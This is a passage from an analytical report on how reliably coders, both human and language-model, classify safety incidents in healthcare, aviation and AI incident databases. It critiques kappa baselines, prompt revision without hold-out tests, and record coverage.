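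Lucian Leape, who co-wrote the Institute of Medicine report, dismissed Hayward and Hofer's result as based on too small a sample and on "statistical torturing". The British data weaken the complaint about sample size, because different doctors reviewing different deaths were about equally unreliable. A commentary from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) suggested that the reviewers might have wanted to show that things weren't as bad as people said. It also noted that their 6 percent was close to the 8 percent in an earlier study whose reviewers had no such motive. The similarity is some evidence against a large bias, but two groups can reach similar totals while counting different deaths.

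The critics have a stronger case if the typical reviewer is wrong. A doctor who disagrees with everyone else may have spotted an error that the others missed, and averaging would hide it. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues themselves warn that nobody has shown that these ratings match the true chance of preventing a death. They would rather ask reviewers how good the care was than count preventable deaths.

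Reliability was also low in other studies of deaths. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four doctors reviewed a summary of each death, and the reliability of a single rating was 0.14. Four-fifths of the ratings were zero on a scale of 0 to 100, which left few differences between deaths for reviewers to agree on. A systematic review of 23 studies by Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) found single-review kappas from 0.10 to 0.50 for deaths and from 0.21 to 0.76 for adverse events.

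### Would a better definition help?

Klein and colleagues attribute their committee's inconsistent verdicts to the lack of an agreed definition of "preventable". The committee called 17 adverse events preventable in the first round and 11 in the second, with 10 events called preventable both times (kappa 0.32). Kappa was 0.64 when the same specialist presented the case in both rounds, but 0.03 when the specialist changed. The presenter may therefore have strongly influenced the verdict, even though at least four members attended each meeting and the committee decided together. However, these subgroups are very small, and the interval around 0.03 extends up to 0.55.

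A clear definition might help somewhat, but which one is used seems to matter little. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* compared three published instruments for judging whether someone could have prevented a drug's harm. One is based on best practice, one on whether there was an error, and one on an algorithm. Ratings from the three instruments agreed almost perfectly, with kappas from 0.88 to 0.99. But when different clinicians used the same instrument, kappa was only 0.53 to 0.55, and 0.30 to 0.40 for telling "definitely" from "probably" preventable.

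The clinicians therefore disagreed mainly about the cases, and using a different instrument would not have changed that. They still agreed more than reviewers of deaths usually do, perhaps because comparing a prescription with accepted practice is easier than judging whether a very ill patient would have lived.

### How discussion raises the figures

Many healthcare researchers have reviewers discuss their disagreements, and some calculate agreement afterwards. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three reviewers worked in pairs on a yes-or-no question about the cause of each outcome. Kappas for the three pairs were 0.30, 0.33 and 0.14 at first, and 0.62, 0.76 and 0.67 after the reviewers rated the cases again. Readers who saw only the later figures would think the question was fairly easy to answer.

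Klein and colleagues cite an earlier American study that tested whether such gains are real. Thirteen doctors reviewed records of patients with serious complications, such as kidney failure, and rated how far medical care was responsible. They then discussed their differences in pairs and rated the records again. Reliability rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between doctors from different pairs, because different pairs often settled on different answers.

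Even before any discussion, members of the same pair agreed more than doctors from different pairs. People who work together regularly seem to pick up each other's habits. Shared habits could also have raised the ICPS kappas, which measured agreement within one pair.

Double coding only a small part of the data adds to the uncertainty. In *Prescribing errors in children*, a second pharmacist reviewed a random 5 percent of patients. Random selection avoids bias, but such a small sample will include few of the rarest and most severe errors. In *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, pharmacists checked every severity score a second time and discussed any differences, calling in a third pharmacist if necessary. The final agreed scores can't show how often the first two pharmacists disagreed.

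### Is "what" easier to agree on than "why" or "how badly"?

The studies differ in their material, coders and categories, so comparing kappas between them is risky. Two of them measured several judgements by the same reviewers:

| Judgement | Gaal and colleagues | Klein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there was an incident | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Type | 0.64 | not measured |
| Cause | 0.74 | 0.50 |
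| Severity | 0.63 | not measured |
| Preventability | included in the first row | 0.32 |

There is little evidence that sorting causes into a few broad categories is much harder than sorting incident types, once the coders have settled which causes to classify. Agreement falls from "what" at the top of the column to "why" at the bottom in Klein's study, though the figure for cause is based on only nine cases, and there is no such steady fall in Gaal's. The Eindhoven trial's 0.70 for main causes is also close to the 0.73 for incident types in the co-worker complaints. Finding the causes is harder, and agreement on how many there were was only 0.45.

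There is better evidence that reviewers agree more about what happened to the patient than about how well staff did their jobs. In *Peer review of the quality of care*, five measures of patients' outcomes had a reliability above 0.40, but no measure of the care process did. In a study described in AHRQ's *Health Care Quality*, nurses and physicians reviewed the same records. Their agreement was fair to moderate on whether there had been complications, but barely better than chance on the quality of care.

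Reviewers agree least on preventability, which requires them to guess what would have happened if staff had acted differently. Potential severity requires the same kind of guess. So does deciding whether care caused a patient's decline, since the patient might have declined anyway. This may explain why agreement on whether an adverse event occurred at all is so modest. Reviewers can usually identify the type of incident, such as a fall or a wrong drug, from the report without such a guess.

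### What a mature classification achieves

Many hospitals still use the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) to record diagnoses and the causes of injuries, although an eleventh came into effect in 2022. The WHO backs ICD-10, and many hospitals employ trained staff to assign its codes, which often affect what the hospitals are paid. Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues (2024), in *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*, reviewed 27 studies of its injury codes. The mean kappa was 0.67, Krippendorff's minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

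That mean covers seven groups of injuries, with averages from 0.48 for self-harm to 0.93 for transport injuries. A hospital record usually shows that a car hit a cyclist, but it may not show whether an overdose was deliberate. Intent doesn't explain all the variation. Codes for abuse, which also depend on someone's conduct, had a kappa of 0.82 in the one study that reported it. Leg injuries averaged only 0.54, with individual results from 0.26 to 0.95, even though a fracture is visible on an X-ray. ICD-10 codes can be so specific about the site and kind of injury that two coders who agree an ankle is broken may still choose different codes.

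Paleczny and colleagues also checked validity, mostly against a full review of the patient's chart. On average, the codes identified 62 percent of the injuries they should have. They identified 36 percent of self-harm cases, so a health ministry that used them to count self-harm would miss nearly two-thirds of cases. Even the transport codes, on which coders agreed almost perfectly, missed about a quarter of transport injuries.

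## Coding trials of AI incident taxonomies

Coders of AI incidents work mostly from news stories and rarely have a patient's chart or a crash investigation to consult. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well these coders agree. The trials so far are small, and several test language models as coders alongside people.

### The MIT pilot

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is a set of public dashboards that show trends in the AIID's reports. A language model assigns all the labels, because reports are arriving too fast for people to read them all. Simon Mylius, who built the tool, reported in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that spot-checks had found some errors. Roughly 20 percent of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human would give. Mylius therefore called the trends "illustrative". Others have since used the trends anyway,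 including the 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well the labels hold up. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents, one from each of the seven MIT domains and one more from each of the three most common domains. Working separately, and using only what was in the reports, they classified each incident in five ways:

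- **Harm severity:** how serious the harm was, with a separate rating for each of 10 types of harm.
- **EU AI Act risk level:** minimal, limited, high or unacceptable, following the European Union's AI law.
- **Causal taxonomy:** the three MIT fields for entity, intent and timing.
- **Domain:** one of seven.
- **Subdomain:** one of 24.

MIT measured agreement on the two ordered scales with a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between ratings. The reviewers' agreement was 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level. The 0.31 may partly reflect the rarity of some types of harm, but it also means that the reviewers often disagreed about the harms that at least one of them saw.

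The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels, which MIT compared with labels from eight language models. With the original prompt (the written instructions given to the model), every model did better than the human baseline on the causal taxonomy, and most came close to it on domain and subdomain. The models did badly on the EU risk level, where four of the eight had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than would be expected by chance.

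MIT then had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read all the models' reasoning about the EU risk level, especially where they had disagreed with the consensus. Opus 4.6 proposed five clarifications to the prompt, which MIT tested separately and then together on the same 10 incidents. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

### Why matching the baseline proves little

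MIT concluded that classification by language models has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline". That is a generous reading of the pilot.

The two reviewers' agreement of 0.31 is an easy baseline for a model to reach, and a model that reaches it could still disagree with the consensus about many of the harms that matter. Matching an agreement of 0.80 would have been an achievement.

The comparison also favours the models. MIT measured the human baseline by comparing two reviewers' labels before they discussed them, but compared the models with the labels the reviewers agreed on afterwards. Suppose the reviewers initially gave the same label to 6 of 10 incidents, then each accepted the other's label on two of the remaining four. Each reviewer's original labels would match the consensus on 8 incidents. A model that matched it on 6 would "meet the human baseline" despite matching fewer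 consensus labels than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare the model with each reviewer's original labels, or compare both the model and a third reviewer with the consensus.

The consensus labels for MIT's 10 incidents are uncertain, because another two AI researchers might have settled on different ones, just as different pairs of doctors often settled on different answers about the same patients. This could make a model look worse than it is as well as better, since a model could be right where the consensus is wrong.

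Finally, MIT tested the revised prompt on the same incidents it had used to revise it. Opus 4.6 wrote the clarifications after seeing where the models had gone wrong, so some improvement on those incidents was almost guaranteed. Researchers would need a hold-out test to find out whether the clarifications help with other incidents. In such a test, they finalise the instructions first and then try them on incidents not used to write them. MIT recognises this and plans to set aside human-reviewed incidents for it. It also treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

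The models' failures are more informative than their successes, because falling well short of a weak baseline is a bad sign even in a small sample. MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 gave the same answers 94 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. Because a model doesn't remember its earlier answers, this is a cleaner test of consistency than asking people to recode incidents after a few weeks. The test can rule out an erratic coder, but a consistent model may still repeat the same mistake every time.

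MIT promised a larger study, with more incidents, and said it would then relabel the whole database. Even before the pilot came out, MIT told users of its *AI Incident Tracker* dashboard that the tool's agreement with experts was "comparable" to agreement between two experts, and that an article was forthcoming. On the project's main page, *How is AI harming us?*, MIT said it had not yet completed a systematic validation study. The larger study does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

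### Other trials of language models as coders

Two other research teams have published trials on AIID incidents. The human figures from the second team are averages over all pairs of raters.

| Judgement | Kappa between humans | Kappa between model and humans | After revising the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues: did the incident happen at work? | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
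| Which work tasks involved AI? | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Did the AI's unwanted traits cause the incident? | 0.87 | 0.90 | not revised |
| Mengesha and colleagues: driverless cars, overall match | 0.56 | 0.69 | not revised |
| Driverless cars, right kind of harm | 0.80 | 0.51 | not revised |
| Chatbots and self-harm, overall match | 0.68 | 0.81 | not revised |
| Chatbots and self-harm, right kind of subject | 0.51 | 0.41 | not revised |

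In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to sort 1,256 incidents. They tested each step on 100 incidents, ten times as many as MIT, but they revised two of their prompts after studying the errors and retested them on the same 100 incidents. The rises from 0.66 to 0.85 and from 0.76 to 0.97 therefore have the same weakness as MIT's final result. The original scores, 0.66 and 0.76, are the better guide to performance on new incidents, and both are below the human baseline.

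Their main finding is that 83 percent of workplace incidents stem from AI systems with traits that workers did not want, such as an "imaginative" legal assistant that invents court cases. That figure depends on the third judgement, in which GPT-5 assessed whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had had the opposite trait. Doctors who were asked a similar question about preventable deaths agreed very poorly, so the two researchers' agreement of 0.87 is surprising.

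The difference may come from the method. The researchers read GPT-5's answers and marked whether they agreed, instead of answering the question themselves. A person may accept a plausible answer that they would probably not have chosen. The same applies to the second judgement in the table, but not to the first, for which the researchers labelled the incidents themselves. A kappa of 0.90 between the model and people who have read its answers is weak evidence that people would reach those answers independently.

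*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design. The team, which includes Mylius and others who work on the MIT tracker or the AIID, had three or four people label the same incidents without seeing the model's answers. They treated the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as one more rater. Raters answered true, false or "indeterminate" to two questions: whether the incident involved the right kind of subject (a driverless car, for instance) and whether it involved the right kind of harm. An incident was an overall match if both answers were true.

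On overall matches, the model agreed with people more closely than they agreed with each other. On whether a driverless-car incident involved the right kind of harm, it did much worse, with a kappa of 0.51 against 0.80 between people. One possible reason is that the prompt told the model to choose "indeterminate" over "false" when in doubt. Either answer rules out an overall match, so confusing the two lowers kappa for the separate judgements without changing overall agreement. This confusion would not affect a list of matching incidents, but it would affect an estimate of how many more incidents might match, because that estimate comes from the "indeterminate" answers.

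Mengesha and colleagues call their trial a sanity check. They ran one model once, on two questions. One human rater agreed with the model perfectly, which led them to suspect that the rater had seen its labels.

Errors on single incidents can also matter a lot in this system, because the model estimates how many cases of harm each incident contains. For chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, the model found 2 incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but its estimate of the cases of harm rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the 2025 incidents were individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must come from a few reports about large numbers of users, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI. Misclassifying one such report could change the total far more than misclassifying all the individual cases and safety tests, but it would barely change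 an average kappa.

Some researchers have several models vote, as *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) does with three models and 6,639 incidents. Voting removes some random errors but cannot remove errors the models share, and models trained on similar text may well share many.

### The child-incident study

The largest of these trials by number of incidents used only human coders. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents involving children, most from the OECD's monitor. Two coders independently gave each incident a category of harm to the child, a category of wider harm to society, and one "failure mode", meaning the mechanism most directly involved. They also flagged incidents where the reports did not confirm the harm and they had to assume a plausible worst case.

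Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on 150 randomly chosen incidents before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes, and kappa was 0.58 for the worst-case flags. The failure-mode figure barely reaches Krippendorff's minimum, so they call everything that depends on it provisional.

They also report where the coders disagreed most, which few studies do. The coders had difficulty distinguishing violations of contextual norms (using AI in a way that breaks expectations about what is appropriate for children) from failures to comply with regulations, and improper use from malicious use.

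The first boundary separates 398 norm violations from 227 regulatory failures, which together make up 47 percent of all incidents. An incident in which a company offers an unsuitable chatbot to 13-year-olds may well fit both categories, but the coders had to pick one. Any claim that one of these causes is growing faster than the other is therefore doubtful.

The study's main finding is more reliable. Jiao and colleagues group the failure modes into four families. Human, organisational and deployment failures account for 779 incidents, and technical failures of the model account for only 196. Confusing the two modes doesn't change either total, because both belong to the first of these families. Improper and malicious use also belong to a single family. Agreement on the four families was probably higher than 0.67, and Jiao and colleagues could have strengthened their case by reporting it.

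The alpha of 0.73 for harm gives almost no information about agreement on the rare categories. Six of the eleven categories of harm to the child have 14 incidents or fewer in the whole collection, so a random sample of 150 would on average include no more than one or two from each. Both coders labelled nearly all the incidents, so the team could have calculated agreement on the full set and reported it for each category.

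The study also includes the Kenwood incident, whose coding shows why agreement between coders doesn't establish validity. Jiao and colleagues code the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms, and the primary failure as "general robustness and reliability", much like the AIID's label. They list the lack of a human confirmation step before the armed response as a contributing failure, but the system had such a step, and the principal missed the resulting cancellation. Two coders with the same incomplete summary could easily agree on the wrong account. They might then recommend adding a human check that already existed, when the school needed a better way to tell people the result.

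### Why engineering schemes score higher

Engineers who classify failures in their own field report much better agreement. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) sorts 156 serious outages and faults in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers into four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. Two people tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it where they disagreed. Five engineers then divided up the incidents, and a second round of independent labels for 31 of them gave a kappa of 0.89.

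In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 failures of AI systems into six classes, such as "integration" and "safety and compliance". Bajaj reports that a machine-learning engineer at Meta, given only the class definitions and the incident descriptions, chose the same class as Bajaj for all 20 incidents in a sample.

The obvious explanations for such high figures are few categories, small samples and detailed records. Comparing these trials with those based on public reports helps to distinguish between these explanations.

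| Trial | What coders read | Categories | Incidents | Agreement between humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj | Descriptions based on court records, official filings, company reports and press | 6 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Internal logs and reports written after each incident | 4 | 31 | 0.89 |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, workplace or not | Mostly news | 2 | 100 | 0.79 |
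| Jiao and colleagues, harm | Public reports | 11 | 150 | 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues, worst-case flag | Public reports | 2 | 150 | 0.58 |
| MIT, EU risk level | Mostly news | 4 | 10 | 0.56 (weighted) |

Coders can disagree even when a scheme has few categories. Agreement was below 0.60 on both the EU risk level, which has four categories like the outage scheme, and the worst-case flag, which is yes or no. Both require a judgement that coders can't settle from the reports. The EU risk level depends on a legal category, and the worst-case flag on harm that may never have happened. Schemes with more categories can still produce high agreement. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted failures in teams of AI agents into 14 failure modes and reported a kappa of 0.88. Their coders had full transcripts of what the agents had written and done.

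Small samples make the figures uncertain, but not necessarily too high. With 20 agreements out of 20, the true rate could be as low as about 83 percent. In the outage trial, the 95 percent interval for kappa runs from 0.75 to 1.00. Ranganathan and colleagues put raw agreement at about 90 percent, which would mean three disagreements in 31, but a kappa of 0.89 fits two better. A third disagreement would have lowered kappa to roughly 0.83. Taken together, small trials can still mislead readers, because researchers who get a perfect score by luck are probably keener to publish it than those who get a poor one.

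Detailed records are the most convincing explanation. Microsoft's engineers had logs, error rates and a written account of each root cause, so much of the diagnosis was already done. But they also knew the service well and had revised the rulebook with colleagues, and the trial can't separate the effect of better records from that of shared knowledge. Researchers could test the effect of records by giving one group of coders the news stories about Kenwood and similar incidents, and another group the official investigations.

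Both engineering trials also made the task easier in ways that do little to improve validity. When an outage had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues told coders to choose the one that appeared first in the incident summary. Two coders can follow that rule perfectly, but the label then depends partly on how someone wrote the summary.

A simple keyword program that Bajaj developed on the trial's 50 descriptions gave the expected class for 49 of them. This suggests that the wording contained strong clues to the answers, though it doesn't show that the program would work on other descriptions. As Bajaj discloses, the outside coder wrote a related paper that Bajaj cites, and so may have thought about failures in a similar way. The sixth class, "operational" failures, remains untested because Bajaj found no real incidents of that kind to include.

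Bajaj describes four borderline incidents, which is more useful than the perfect score. In two of them, a model invented legal advice or citations. The mechanism belonged under "model drift" and the consequence under "safety and compliance", and both coders classified the incidents by consequence. Other coders could reasonably classify them by mechanism, so the definitions need a rule for such cases.

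### Taxonomies without published agreement figures

Published agreement figures are hard to find for most of the taxonomies used for public AI incidents. Their developers did take steps to improve the labels, and some collected the data needed to measure agreement.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, another public collection of incidents involving AI and algorithms. Two of them trained together on a random 10 percent and coded the rest independently, meeting regularly to resolve every disagreement. Their description of the method doesn't include the rate of disagreement. Consensus produced a single set of labels, but readers can't tell which labels another pair of coders would have changed.

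Li and colleagues' coders could choose up to two of 41 harms and as many of 14 failure modes as applied. If a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. For instance, when a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if that had been the wrong decision. Jiao and colleagues modelled their study closely on Li and colleagues', so their figures are the best available hint of how much agreement Li and colleagues would have found. The figures suggest moderate agreement on failure modes and less on anything that relied on a worst case.

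*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes nine rounds of coding by AIAAIC's volunteers between February and April 2024, which produced more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. After each round, the volunteers compared their labels and revised the definitions that had caused disagreement. Their software calculates Krippendorff's alpha for every incident, and they planned to use the average to track progress, but the paper's main text doesn't report that average.

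This is a sensible way to write definitions. But if the volunteers' agreement rose, it would be hard to separate the effect of the definitions from that of weeks spent discussing them together. Definitions revised until a group agrees, much like a prompt revised until a model agrees, should have a hold-out test, in this case with new incidents and new coders. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had yet tested the taxonomy.

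GMF's developers dealt with uncertainty by tagging about half of their labels "potential". They also asked coders to link each label to a passage in the reports and explain their reasoning. These links and explanations make labels easier to check, but they don't show how often a second coder would choose the same label or tag. Pittaras and McGregor suggested that later versions could set minimum levels of agreement, but they reported no agreement figure for the first 41 incidents.

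In a trial of GMF, two coders may agree because both have copied an earlier guess, since coders infer causes partly from earlier labels. If a face recognition failure was once wrongly attributed to biased data, coders could give later failures the same label. Researchers could measure this effect by hiding the earlier labels from half the coders. They would also have to freeze the list of categories, because GMF lets coders add new ones.

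CSET had the most formal procedure. It applied its harm taxonomy to nearly 300 AIID incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and has since stopped. Two annotators classified every incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results, and a random selection went through a further quality check. CSET doesn't seem to have published how often the annotators agreed.

Others may still be able to calculate agreement between annotators, because the AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts separate pages for individual annotators' labels, including *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. Krippendorff's alpha would work even if different pairs of annotators coded different incidents. The result might be too high if annotators corrected their labels after the review, which the pages don't make clear. Anyone calculating it would also have to decide how to treat "maybe", an answer that many of the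 questions allow. Counting "yes" against "maybe" as a full disagreement would lower the figure, and leaving out every "maybe" would remove many of the hardest cases.

The labels could also show where disagreements begin, because CSET split its central judgement into steps. Annotators first say whether tangible harm occurred, ignoring any role of AI. They then say whether an AI system was involved, whether its behaviour can be directly linked to the harm, and whether an identifiable person or organisation was harmed. If annotators agreed about the harm but not about the link, CSET would need to revise its definition of the link but not its definition of harm. Comparing annotators' existing answers on tangible and intangible harm would also test Hoffmann and Frase's expectation that people agree more readily about tangible harm.

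## How coverage was tested in aviation and healthcare

Coders can agree on every label and still miss much of what goes wrong. A taxonomy can leave few events in "other" (good category coverage) even though few events reach the database (poor record coverage). The reverse can also happen.

A hospital might have a category for missed diagnoses that stays almost empty because doctors rarely report them. Every report would fit a category, so category coverage would be perfect, but record coverage would be poor. Another hospital might record every missed diagnosis but have nowhere to put them except "other", which it could fix by adding a category. The first hospital would have to look for missed diagnoses elsewhere, such as in patients' charts, and might not realise that it needed to.

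### What ends up in "other"

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of officials and industry leaders, set up the CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team to write shared categories for accidents and incidents. The team's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) defines 36. "Other" is for anything that no other category covers. "Unknown" is for events with too little information to classify, such as when an aircraft disappears.

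It helps to count incidents coded "other" separately from those coded "unknown", because many "other" codes suggest that the taxonomy lacks a category, while many "unknown" codes suggest that investigators lack facts. In *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden*, Jabin, Steen and colleagues (2023) classified 37 incidents involving health software, first from the original reports and then from the manufacturers' investigations. They couldn't classify four of the investigations, mainly because the text was missing or lacked detail, a problem that new categories would do little to fix.

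*Aviation Occurrence Categories* contains definitions and no counts, so it can't show how often coders use "other". But its list of revisions shows some of what they used to file there. Bird strikes went under "other" until October 2008, when they got their own category. That autumn the team also added categories for hitting obstacles during take-off or landing, for loads slung under helicopters, for glider towing, and for gliders and balloons that lose lift. In 2013 it added categories for navigation errors and illness on board. Coders had previously filed passengers' medical emergencies under cabin safety, so that gap would not have shown up in the count for "other".

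The CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team suggested that users recode their old bird strikes. If a safety office didn't, its data would show a drop in "other" events in 2008 and no bird strikes before then.

Sometimes the team broadened an existing category instead of adding a new one. If a drone loses its radio link and strays off course, coders file the event under loss of control in flight, or under system failure if a broken component caused the lost link. This keeps such events out of "other", but the count of loss-of-control events then includes both stalls by pilots and lost drone signals.

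The "other" rate also depends on coding rules. *ECCAIRS Coding guidelines* (2024), European guidance from Poland's civil aviation authority (ULC), suggests coding problems in flight preparation as "other". Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB) keeps a category only for events that people commonly report or that are uncommon but important, according to its *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*. It gives rare, minor events no category of their own because it thinks a simple scheme produces better data.

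A taxonomy can achieve a low "other" rate just by naming a few common events. Turbulence accounted for 26 of the 101 airliner accidents in Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). A better check is whether "other" contains the worst events. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) classified 393 harmful events at three American hospitals. "Other" contained 26 of them (7 percent), but 5 of the 22 events at the two highest levels of severity (23 percent). Some of these events may originally have had their own category, since the researchers list heart attacks and anaesthesia among their categories but their published table has no row for either.

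### What HFACS users had to add

HFACS users found gaps when they applied it to new kinds of work. The original 17 categories did not include a separate one for physical surroundings, which matter a great deal to mechanics, who may work at night, outdoors or in a cramped space. The US Navy's maintenance version, HFACS-ME, therefore has a "working conditions" group for the environment, equipment and workspace. The later general version of HFACS, which Ergai tested, has categories for the physical and the technological environment. The phone display at Kenwood would probably fit the technological category better than "resource management".

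HERA-JANUS, which covers air traffic control, also keeps the task and the equipment separate. The US military's nanocodes mostly split existing categories into finer ones, so they improved detail more than coverage.

These additions show that a taxonomy's coverage depends on the domain. HFACS could have had an "other" rate of zero for pilots and still lacked categories needed for maintenance crews.

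### Thirteen types and no misfits

The most favourable result for category coverage comes from de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012), *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*. They classified 1,015 reports from a 700-bed Dutch university hospital using the thirteen ICPS incident types. The sample included 736 staff reports and 235 patient complaints from 2007, and 44 cases from 2008 in which a committee reviewing deaths had found avoidable harm. Every report fitted at least one type, and they concluded that no categories were missing from ICPS. A second coder agreed reasonably well with the labels (kappa 0.73).

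Their conclusion goes further than the result supports. Some types are so broad that few events could fall outside them. "Clinical process/procedure", for example, covers both a missed diagnosis and a postponed operation. The researchers had also excluded 59 complaints about matters such as billing. That is reasonable in a study of patient safety, but it means the perfect score applies only to events they considered relevant.

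The same study found that the three sources contained very different mixes of events. To compare two sources, de Feijter and colleagues used an index of overlap, which takes the smaller of the two shares in each category and adds these up:

overlap = sum over all categories of min(share in source A, share in source B)

Identical mixes of categories score 1, and mixes with no categories in common score 0. Staff reports scored 0.32 against complaints and 0.31 against the death reviews. A score of 0.32 means that about two-thirds of the complaints would have to move to a different category to match the mix in the staff reports.

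Diagnosis shows the problem most clearly, accounting for 0.8 percent of the items in staff reports and 16 percent of those in the death reviews. That is about 7 items from 736 staff reports and about 8 from 44 deaths (some reports had more than one label). Doctors may not learn that a diagnosis was wrong until much later, or may see no point in reporting it by then. The reviewed patients had all died, so their cases aren't typical of the hospital, but a safety team with only the staff reports could easily conclude that diagnosis was hardly a problem.

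### Complaints matched with staff reports

The Dutch reports were anonymous, so de Feijter and colleagues couldn't tell when two sources described the same event. *Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) did link reports of the same event, matching 5,265 complaints from five years at a large London hospital with 81,077 staff reports. It found 446 events in both, which is 0.6 percent of the staff reports. Even that overstates how often complainants and staff independently noticed the same event, because staff had filed 123 of these reports after a patient raised a concern.

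Van Dael and colleagues then looked for other problems during the same periods of care. Patients described 582 that staff hadn't reported, and staff reported 127 that patients hadn't mentioned. The comparison favours patients somewhat, because the complaints defined the periods. The kinds of problem each group added are more informative than the counts. Staff mainly added medication errors, problems with diagnostic tests, pressure ulcers and falls. Patients added communication failures, disrespect and ignored warnings, as well as clinical mistakes.

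The researchers had to use two taxonomies because the national scheme for staff reports has no category for failing to listen to a patient. Poor record coverage can therefore hide poor category coverage. If staff never report ignoring a patient's pain, nobody discovers that the scheme has no category for it.

Patients and staff also disagreed about severity. Staff had recorded low harm, no harm or a near miss for 69 percent of the 78 shared events that patients said had led to major harm or death. Van Dael and colleagues didn't try to establish who was right. Patients may blame a mistake for harm that was a known risk of surgery, and staff may file a report before the full harm is apparent. A chart of severe incidents would look very different depending on whose account the hospital used.

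### Staff reports compared with patients' charts

Reviewing case notes is slower than collecting reports, but it doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report. For *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, Sari, Sheldon and colleagues took a random sample of 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Nurses checked the case notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors decided whether there had been an incident. Of the 324 incidents found, 270 were only in the notes, 21 only in the staff reports and 33 in both. Patients were harmed in 110 admissions, and staff had reported harmful incidents in only six of them.

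The table shows how the mix of events varied by source in this study and the Dutch one. The English percentages are approximate because the published rows for individual types add up to 310 incidents, not 324.

| Type of event | Share of staff reports | Share in other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Sari and colleagues: falls | 54% | 16% in case notes |
| Drug problems | 13% | 6% in case notes |
| Unplanned readmissions | 0% | 28% in case notes |
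| Infections | 0% | 15% in case notes |
| De Feijter and colleagues: diagnosis | 0.8% | 9.7% in complaints, 16% in death reviews |
| Procedures and treatment | 7.7% | 20% in complaints, 40% in death reviews |
| Rude or inconsiderate behaviour | 0.3% | 22.2% in complaints |

A manager at the English hospital would have started with falls if they relied on staff reports, but with readmissions if they relied on the case notes. Part of this difference comes from reporting rules. Not all hospitals expected staff to report readmissions, and some recorded infections in a separate system. Staff reported 54 (39 percent) of the 139 incidents that they should always have reported. Falls made up 54 percent of those reports and 41 percent of the same kinds of incident in the notes, so the gap was much smaller for these incidents.

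The chart review was also biased toward finding unplanned readmissions, which the nurses were bound to notice because unplanned readmission was one of the 18 warning signs. It is also a sign of trouble rather than a type of mistake.

Two overlapping sources can also give a rough idea of how many incidents both missed. Of the 139 incidents that staff should have reported, 118 were in the notes, 54 in the reports and 33 in both. If the two sources caught incidents independently, then:

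estimated total = (118 × 54) / 33 ≈ 193

The reports included 28 percent of the incidents in the notes, so the calculation assumes that they included 28 percent of all incidents. This implies that about 54 incidents appeared in neither source. The true number is probably higher, because a nurse who reports a fall is also likely to write it in the notes, so the two sources overlap more than independent ones would.

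The reporting systems did even worse at the three American hospitals that Classen and colleagues studied. Reviewers read 795 patients' charts and looked for triggers, such as an antidote or an abnormal blood test, that might indicate harm. They found 354 of the 393 harmful events this way. An automated search of billing codes found 35, and staff had reported 4.

These three counts add up to 393. Either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers credited each event to only one method, in which case staff may have reported more than four events. The researchers all had ties to the institute that developed the trigger method and paid for part of the study. However, a fuller review at one of the hospitals also found that staff reports had identified none of the patients who suffered harm.

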